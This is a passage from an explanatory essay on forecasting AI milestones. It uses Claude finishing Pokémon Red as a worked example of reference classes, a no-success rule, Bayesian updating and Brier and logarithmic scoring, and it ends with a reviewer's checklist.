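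- **Recognizing that no plan exists.** The o1-preview model correctly identified 27% of impossible Blocksworld problems and gave a full but useless plan for 54%. This result dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.
- **Organizing events.** In August 2026, in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra judged that AI was still far from organizing a 100-guest wedding unaided. She was unsure about a child's birthday party for about 20 guests.

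In Bohnet and colleagues' results for the easier version, with one target block per tower, about 58% of Gemini 3 Pro's plans were valid and only 21% were optimal. These totals don't fit their claim that the model's plans were optimal whenever it succeeded.

Long games are in between. Claude has finished *Pokémon Red*, but no agent tested by Fujinuma and colleagues came close to the human speedrunning record, a much higher standard than a child's performance. In the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, Cotra found a project whose agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 runs two levels higher, even with a harness built for the game. She had asked for the win rate of a top player with 50 hours of practice.

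In the planning problems where the gap closed quickly, the prompt states all the rules, any valid plan counts, and a program can check the answer, which also makes such problems convenient for training. Planning a wedding has none of these features. In *Pokémon Red*, any route to the end counts and it is clear when the player has won, but the player has to discover much of the map along the way. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, still treats it as an open question whether reliability over such tasks improves with scale at all.

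### Gaps that stayed open for years

The third class contains tasks where machines improved visibly for years but still fell short. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, has estimated how long AI took to cross the range of human performance in several fields. The table adds driving and housework.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | 49 |
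| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the champion, 1994 | 38 |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Best in the world, 2017 | Over 30 |
| *StarCraft* | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | 20 |
| Eye scans for diabetic damage | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 |
| ImageNet photo labelling | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |
| Driving in one service area | No car finished a desert course, 2004 | Public taxis without drivers, 2020 | 16 |
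| Driving wherever people can | 2004 | Open | 22+ |
| Ordinary housework | A robot folds towels, 2010 | Open | 16+ |

Some of the dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its start date from a graph with no stated source. Its end date is the year a program's rating passed the highest human rating, nine years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match. Ending at the match instead would shorten the gap to 40 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers beginner-level play partly from a television demonstration, and establishes only that the crossing took at least 33 years.

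*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) could show only that programs had passed beginners by 1987, not when they first did. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses a match against one strong professional as its end point. Such vagueness generally arises because researchers often test programs only against experts, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes, so the lower end of the human range goes unmeasured.

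A forecaster asking when Claude would play like a child should use the time from the first program to beginner level, and one asking when it would challenge a speedrunner should use the time from beginner to champion. The first chess program already played like a human beginner, and *StarCraft* programs could probably beat a new player from the start. Draughts took about four years from the first program to beginner level, and Go took less than 19. The long waits in these games came between beginner and champion. The order was reversed for labelling photographs, where AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that AI took over 14 years to match an untrained person and then three to match a trained one.

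Experts' scores also cover a narrower range than beginners', but AI systems can still take years to cross it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* finds that systems for reading eye scans started just below expert level and took around ten years to reach it.

For driving, the length of the gap depends on what counts as closing it. In 2004, no vehicle finished the US Defense Department's first desert race for driverless cars. Waymo opened driverless taxi rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, so by that measure the gap lasted 16 years. It is still open if closing it requires a car that can drive wherever a person can. Growth rates for driving and software are also hard to compare, because METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had to use a separate method for Tesla's driving data.

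A recent Anthropic test with a robot dog shows the same kind of uneven progress. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that in August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 helped a team of non-experts program the dog faster than a team without it. In June 2026, Opus 4.7 working alone was about 20 times as fast as the best of those teams, according to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Backlist's *Anthropic’s Project Fetch* (2026). The dog still failed to fetch the ball, so a forecasting question about whether it would do so would resolve no despite the large gain in programming speed.

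### Biases in the three classes

People who build benchmarks aim for problems just beyond current models, because a test is useless to them if models already pass it or if every model will score zero for ten years. The reference class therefore leaves out both very easy and very hard tasks, and its waiting times are for gaps that experts expected to be measurable soon. Nintendo made *Pokémon Red* for children, so its difficulty was not chosen this way.

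Developers can also train models for a popular benchmark, either directly or on similar problems. Akhtar and colleagues think this repeated optimization helps explain why older benchmarks are more often saturated, although their data can't show the cause. Keeping the test questions private didn't seem to help, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, so this is weak evidence.

A benchmark launched after August 2024 could not have stayed open for more than 26 months by October 2026, which also biases the sample toward short lifetimes. Including cases that are still open reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because a forecaster still has to guess how much longer those cases will stay open. Most of the benchmark evidence came after March 2025, so using it to "predict" the Pokémon result is partly hindsight.

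The slow class has the opposite problem. People remember driverless cars because companies promised them early and delivered them late, but hardly anyone remembers Floortile, so a list of famous failures will make almost any gap look permanent. The AI Impacts figures, by contrast, leave out some of the longest waits, because the project looked at intellectual skills in which machines had already surpassed people. Most of the figures also describe programs that specialists wrote for one game, so they may be a poor guide to a general model that improves with every release.

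Finally, a gap may close only on the test itself. Fable 5 finished *FireRed* but made much slower progress in Hu's fan-made game. A reference class of benchmark scores can help predict when models will reach a given score, but it is much less useful for predicting when they will have the ability that the score is supposed to represent.

### When every release so far has failed

A forecaster with no suitable class can still use the record itself. Suppose every release has the same chance *p* of finishing the task, and the forecaster starts out considering all values of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance that *n* releases all fail is then the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over those values:

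∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1).

In the same way, the chance that *n* + *m* releases all fail is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *m* releases fail when the first *n* already have:

P(no success in the next *m* releases) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

By March 2025, four Claude releases had failed to finish *Pokémon Red*. The chance that the next *m* releases would also fail was 5/(5 + *m*). This gave the next release a 17% chance of finishing and put the median wait at five more releases. The chance that the next 20 would all fail was 20%. Because the mean wait under this formula is infinite, the median is a better summary.

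Opus 4.7 was the seventh further release, after Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The rule gave a 58% chance of success by then, so the result was close to the middle of the forecast.

Turning this into a date requires a release schedule. At the previous year's pace of about one release every four months, the fifth further release would have come out around October 2026. Anthropic sped up, and the fifth, Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025. The forecast therefore predicted slightly too few releases and a date about five months too late.

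The number of attempts is also debatable, since Anthropic released Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on the same day and they were hardly independent. The rule also has a version for calendar time. If every constant hazard rate is equally likely beforehand, a gap that has been open for time *T* stays open for a further time *t* with probability *T*/(*T* + *t*).

| What the forecaster counts | Failures or time by March 2025 | Median further wait | Actual wait | Chance of success by then |
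|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every release in the record | 4 | 5 | 7 | 58% |
| Version numbers (3, 3.5, 3.7 and so on) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| Only releases with a public run | 1 | 2 | 7 | 78% |
| Months since Claude 3.0 Sonnet | 12 | 12 | 14 | 54% |

The result is unsurprising under all four counts, mostly because the rule spreads its probability widely. The calendar version's 90% interval runs from less than a month to 19 years. The same formula gives the housework gap, which has been open for at least 16 years, a 24% chance of closing within the next five.

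Claude releases clearly do not all have the same chance of closing a gap. If each release instead counts as *r* times as many independent attempts as the one before, the chances of failure are (1 − *p*), (1 − *p*)^*r*, (1 − *p*)^(*r*²) and so on. The same integral still works, with the total number of attempts in place of the number of releases.

| Growth per release, *r* | Chance for the next release | Median further release | Chance that the next six all fail |
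|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no improvement) | 17% | Fifth | 45% |
| 1.2 | 25% | Third | 24% |
| 1.5 | 36% | Second | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | First | 2% |

Six more releases did fail, so the versions that assumed fast growth did worse than the one that assumed none, even though Claude was improving. All four versions start by giving the first release an even chance of finishing, on average, but Claude 3.0 Sonnet couldn't leave the house. The simple rule overestimated where the models started and ignored how fast they were improving, and these two errors roughly cancelled out.

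These errors stop cancelling when the forecaster updates. After ten failures by the spring of 2026, the simple rule put the median for the first finished game at the eleventh further release and gave Opus 4.7 only a 1 in 12 chance of finishing. The rule counts only finished games, so it gave no weight to Opus 4.6 having already reached the last cave before the Elite Four.

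## Making, updating and scoring a dated forecast

The no-success rule uses Claude's record in the game, and the horizon calculation uses its record in software. They go wrong for different reasons, so a forecaster can reasonably average their results. The example below is a forecast of when a Claude model will finish *Pokémon Red* on Hershey's stream. The forecast is dated 31 March 2025, and every input was public by then. But nobody made it at the time, and hindsight may have influenced the choice of assumptions.

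### The forecast of March 2025

The forecast needs a release schedule. At the previous year's pace of about one release every four months, the next two would come out in June and October 2025, with later ones every February, June and October.

The forecast also allows two months for each model to play the game. Hershey told Engadget that he would probably try Pokémon with each new model, so the forecast assumes every release gets a run. At the stream's pace of about 6,000 steps a day, two months is enough for about 360,000 steps, ten times what 3.7 Sonnet needed for three badges on Anthropic's chart. A model therefore has to come out by the end of October to finish by the end of that year.

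3.7 Sonnet was still playing, but the forecast counts it as a failure. In the week of its release, Hershey told The Information that he suspected it would not finish.

The no-success rule gives the first estimate of the chance of success. After four failures, the chance that at least one of the next *m* releases finishes is *m*/(5 + *m*).

The second comes from the horizon calculation. To allow for doubt about how well software skill carries over to a game, the forecast treats the number of times Claude's horizon had to double as normally distributed around 4.7, with a standard deviation of 2.3. If *d* is the number of days from 3.7 Sonnet's release to the last release that leaves time to play, and *D* is the doubling time, then

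P(finished) = Φ((*d*/*D* − 4.7)/2.3),

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The forecast averages the results for doubling times of 207 days and four months, METR's long-run trend and the middle of its range for a possible speed-up.

Neither estimate had a track record on questions like this, so each gets half the weight.

| By the end of | Further releases in time | No-success rule | Trend | Combined |
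|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 | 29% | 9% | 19% |
| 2026 | 5 | 50% | 39% | 44% |
| 2027 | 8 | 62% | 71% | 66% |

The combined chance passes 50% in April 2027, eleven months after Claude actually finished. It was already 27% by the end of May 2026, so finishing that early was not a great surprise.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
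|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 44% | 66% |
| A release every two months | 27% | 53% | 74% |
| Four months to play the game | 11% | 36% | 60% |
| Doubling every 207 days only | 17% | 36% | 56% |
| Doubling every four months only | 20% | 52% | 77% |
| Human time of 9 hours 38 minutes | 26% | 55% | 73% |
| No-success rule only | 29% | 50% | 62% |
| Trend only | 9% | 39% | 71% |

The delay matters a lot for 2025 because the October release has barely enough time to finish by December. By 2027, the doubling time matters more. The release schedule affects only the no-success rule here, since the trend depends on calendar time. Anthropic in fact sped up to about one release every two months, which would have raised the chance for 2026 to just over half.

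None of these changes raises the chance for 2025 above 29%. A forecaster who gave 90% that spring would have needed a strong reason to expect the next model or two to be very different.

### Three updates

A forecaster can revise a probability by working with odds, the chance of yes divided by the chance of no:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the new evidence if the answer is yes, divided by its probability if the answer is no. The updates here are to the forecast of a finish by the end of 2026, which started at 44%, or odds of 0.79.

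| Date | New evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | — | — | 44% |
| Mid-November 2025 | Four more releases, no fourth badge | 0.5 | 28% |
| Start of February 2026 | Opus 4.5 has eight badges and is in Victory Road | 8 | 76% |
| Mid-April 2026 | Opus 4.6 got there much faster but is stuck | 0.75 | 70% |

**The stall.** The likelihood ratio of 0.5 for the four releases after 3.7 Sonnet has two parts. The first is the failure to finish by mid-November 2025. The March forecast placed about 24% of the chance of finishing by the end of 2026 before that date. Not finishing by then was therefore 76% likely if the answer is yes and certain if it is no, which gives a ratio of 0.76.

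The second part is the missing badge. A plateau can hide steady improvement, so the forecast uses a 40% chance of seeing no new badge if Claude would finish in time and a 60% chance if it would not, a ratio of 0.67. Multiplying 0.76 by 0.67 gives about 0.5.

Traders reacted much more strongly to a shorter stall. During the Opus 4 run, Manifold's probability of a fourth badge fell from 73% on 13 July 2025 to 37% on 3 August, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 0.22 after three weeks. But the traders' question was about one run, and any answer still open when Hershey reset the game would resolve no, so losing three weeks mattered more to them than to someone making a forecast for the end of 2026.

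Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and by the start of February it had won all eight badges and reached the last cave. The ratio of 8 comes from assuming that this much progress by February was 40% likely if Claude would finish in 2026 and 5% likely if it would not.

Changes to the harness made the Rocket Hideout easier, which is a reason to use a smaller ratio. Better recall of discussions about the stream is a less likely explanation, because *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) gives the model's "reliable knowledge cutoff" as March 2025, soon after the stream began.

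*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up*, written while the model was stuck in Victory Road, predicted that Claude would win given unlimited time. It also notes that viewers repeatedly declared the run doomed before Claude stumbled on a solution. Earlier in the same run, according to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, viewers had wondered whether Anthropic had solved all of Claude's main problems with the game. Writing down a ratio for each piece of evidence makes such swings in opinion harder to justify.

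**The last obstacle.** By mid-April 2026, Opus 4.6 had been stuck in Victory Road for weeks. If no Claude model was going to finish that year, Opus 4.6 had to be stuck or out of the running by then. If a Claude model was going to finish, there was perhaps an even chance that it would be a later release. The stall was therefore about half as likely if a model was going to finish as if none was, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5.

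But Opus 4.6 had needed only about 30,000 steps to reach Victory Road. A later release that was equally fast would have months to work on the puzzles before the next reset. The forecast gives this a ratio of 1.5, and the two ratios multiply to 0.75. About three weeks later, Opus 4.7 finished the game.

These ratios are judgements made with the outcome known. If the breakthrough had a ratio of 4 instead of 8, the last two probabilities would have been 61% and 54%. Each ratio must also be conditional on the earlier evidence. A second penalty in February for the four failed releases would count them twice, because the November update already included them.

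### What people forecast at the time

Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, opened the question *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* on 11 March 2025. In a copy of the page from 3 July, the combined forecast from five people had a median of 13 July and a middle 50% range of 12 June to 4 September. They gave a 4.9% chance that Claude would not finish by the end of 2025.

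Each of the two further releases in the March forecast would need a 78% chance of finishing the game for there to be a 95% chance that at least one did. With four releases, each would still need a 53% chance. The median date of 13 July was even harder to defend, because it left time only for 3.7 Sonnet or the next model to finish.

Only five people had made forecasts, and some of them had probably stopped updating, since a quarter of their probability was on dates before 12 June, which had already passed. In a later copy, from between August and October, Metaculus had eight forecasters and estimated a date after 31 December 2025.

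A Metaculus user who followed the question said after Claude's win that the 2025 forecast had clearly overestimated the model's speed. The user took part of the blame for the error, having regularly told the others how the run was going. If those updates influenced the others, the five forecasts were not independent.

The same user said the community had done very well on a new question for 2026, and another reader said that since February its forecasts had mostly been for May or June. That would be an excellent result, but these are two people's summaries, and scoring the question would require its dated probabilities. The question was also easier, because Opus 4.5 had already reached Victory Road by February 2026.

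In March 2025, readers of *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* disagreed widely about how soon AI would improve at the game. One expected *Pokémon Red* to be beaten in under three months. Another thought that AI companies might solve Claude's problems in one year with a stunning insight, or might need ten years or more, and that no evidence favored either timeline. Neither reader gave a probability, so their forecasts can't be scored.

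Traders did better on whether any model would finish a Pokémon game. Manifold's *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* (2025) stood at 85% in June. Its creator had refused to count Gemini's first win because the developer added a specialist for boulder puzzles during the run. The creator then agreed to count a second run because the specialist was there from the start. A forecaster who correctly predicted that Gemini would finish the game could have lost money on the first ruling.

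The price also depended on very few people. One purchase of 1,000 units of play money moved it from 79% to 85%. But the traders were probably right. Another model beat the Champion before Claude did, in a run that began after the release of Claude 4, and by 7 August Manifold had resolved a similar question as yes.

Traders were less sure that a rival would finish the game first. The market *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?* was at 38% on 10 March 2025, when it had only six traders, and resolved yes on 12 June.

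Several people correctly predicted that 3.7 Sonnet would fail but expected the wrong obstacle to stop later runs. Hershey thought the model would struggle in the Safari Zone, which limits the number of steps per visit. In *What will happen during the first run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025), one trader called the zone the "true AI run killer", because each visit also costs money and the supply of money before the Elite Four is finite. Opus 4.5 got through it fairly quickly, after being stuck for weeks in Silph Co., which neither Hershey nor the trader mentioned. When people give a reason for a forecast, the reason is worth checking as well as the result.

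### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability of yes and *o* is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. Lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero if the forecaster was certain and right, and becomes more negative as that probability falls. A 50% forecast scores −0.69 whether or not the event happens.

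Both scores reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*. The expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

The derivative of the expected Brier score with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest when *p* = *q*. The expected logarithmic score, *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), is also best at *p* = *q*. Reporting a probability above or below *q* therefore can't improve the expected score under either rule.

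The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If Metaculus had given 1% instead of 4.9% to a finish after 2025, its Brier score would have risen from 0.90 to 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Its logarithmic score, which has no lower limit, would have dropped from −3.0 to −4.6.

| Forecast | Event | Chance of yes | Outcome | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2025 copy | Claude finishes by end of 2025 | 95% | No | 0.90 | −3.02 |
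| March 2025 example | Claude finishes by end of 2025 | 19% | No | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| March 2025 example | Claude finishes by end of 2026 | 44% | Yes | 0.31 | −0.82 |
| March 2025 example | Claude finishes by end of 2027 | 66% | Yes | 0.11 | −0.41 |
| First update | Claude finishes by end of 2026 | 28% | Yes | 0.51 | −1.26 |
| Second update | Claude finishes by end of 2026 | 76% | Yes | 0.06 | −0.27 |
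| Third update | Claude finishes by end of 2026 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | −0.35 |
| Manifold, 10 March 2025 | Another model beats *Red* first | 38% | Yes | 0.38 | −0.97 |

The example's average Brier score over its three original dates is 0.15, but a single event decided all three, so they don't count as three separate successes. On the 2026 question alone, the example scored worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have.

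The first update made that score even worse. But a stall is evidence against finishing soon, and a forecaster who ignores such evidence will do worse over many questions, even if ignoring it would have helped here.

What counts as a good average Brier score depends on how hard the questions are. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points on mostly geopolitical questions, while prediction markets beat it by only 0.04 on sports.

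Distinguishing skill from luck also takes many questions, so forecasting one long game can't show whether a forecaster is any good. Suppose a forecaster always says 80% and is right 80% of the time. Each Brier score is either 0.04 or 0.64, and the average is 0.16, which is 0.09 better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The standard deviation is 0.24, so the advantage reaches twice its standard error only after about (2 × 0.24/0.09)² ≈ 28 independent questions.

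### Which way forecasts err

For Claude and *Pokémon Red*, the 2025 Metaculus forecasters were about ten months too early, and the example's median was about eleven months too late. Other forecasts of AI progress have also missed in both directions.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra scored the forecasts for 2025 that she had registered in December 2024. She had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she made her forecast. She had underestimated AI companies' annualized revenue, which she expected to reach about $17 billion but which reached about $30.5 billion. Part of that error may come from the starting figure of $4.5 billion, which a friend of hers thought should have been closer to $6.4 billion.

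Her forecasts for 2026 seem to have been too slow. In August, again in Planned Obsolescence, she estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She had given five tasks about an 80% chance of being done by December. She considered two of them done, game play and the hardest International Mathematical Olympiad problem. A simple visual novel was probably done too, while a short video and a child's birthday party were still open.

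Her Pokémon forecast is weaker evidence of underestimation than it looks. If the chance of success was the same every month, an 80% chance between mid-January and the end of December implies a 50% chance by mid-June. Fable 5 finished *FireRed* in June, so if that run met her standard, success came close to the forecast's median date. An 80% forecast that comes true in August isn't by itself evidence of underestimation, because most of the probability was on dates before December.

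Scoring early also makes progress look faster than it was. In August, a milestone could already be counted as met, but none could be counted as missed until the deadline four and a half months later. Cotra points out that her choice of tasks added another bias, because she picked them partly for being easy to specify, and AI systems tend to be better at such tasks. However, people she respected had told her in January that her forecasts were probably too optimistic, so although her forecasts were slow, they were no slower than those people expected.

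The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future of AI, also finds that they underestimate progress on benchmarks. By contrast, the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development published in 2025, found that events had moved more slowly than the scenario.

Part of the difference is what people were forecasting. A benchmark score rises with each new task a model can do, and developers can train for the kinds of tasks in the benchmark. Finishing *Pokémon Red* requires getting past every obstacle, so a model can improve for months and still not finish. *AI 2027* is more like the game because its later events depend on earlier ones, so a delay in one pushes back those that follow.

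A scenario also differs from a median forecast. Events can move more slowly than a very fast scenario and still faster than most experts expected, so the last two findings are consistent.

A forecast also depends on whether the question is about one company's models or any company's. "Any model" questions are easier to satisfy because the fastest company and the most helpful harness both count. In 2025, traders correctly expected some model to finish a Pokémon game, but forecasters who expected Claude to do it were wrong. Anyone using general AI progress to forecast a particular model family should expect that family to trail the leader on some tasks.

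The timing of the forecast probably contributed too. The first Metaculus forecasters made their predictions just after Claude had gone from no badges to three, when it was easy to expect another jump of the same size. By February 2026, forecasters knew where Claude was stuck and how quickly it could reach that point.

These cases don't justify moving every AI forecast earlier or later by a fixed amount. A forecaster with a record of forecasts on similar questions can correct for the average error in that record. Without such a record, it is safer to widen the range in both directions, and to put more probability on late dates when the task has many required steps.

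### A checklist

This list is for someone making a forecast or reviewing one.

1. Does the question specify the event, the deadline, the eligible models, the allowed harness and who decides disputed cases?
2. If there is a human comparison, whose results are they, and do they include people who gave up?
3. Do the results use the same unit and harness? If not, does one release link them, or does the forecast mark a break in the series?
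4. How many runs did each release get, how many went unreported, and what was the rule for stopping them?
5. Which obstacle takes most of the time or causes most of the failures? Has anyone tested why?
6. How much does the date change with a different curve, starting point or horizontal axis?
7. Did the method predict earlier releases that it had not used, about as far ahead as this forecast?
8. Does the reference class include gaps that are still open, and would another plausible class give a very different answer?
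9. Does the forecast state its release schedule, chance of success per release, delay and weights, and show what happens when each one changes?
10. Did every input exist on the date of the forecast?
11. Does it give probabilities for several dates, in a public record that nobody can quietly edit?
12. For each update, how likely was the evidence if the answer is yes, and how likely if it is no? Did an earlier update already count any of it?
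13. Does the forecaster score every forecast at its deadline, including the embarrassing ones, and compare the results with a constant 50% and a simple trend?
14. How many independent events are behind the average score?
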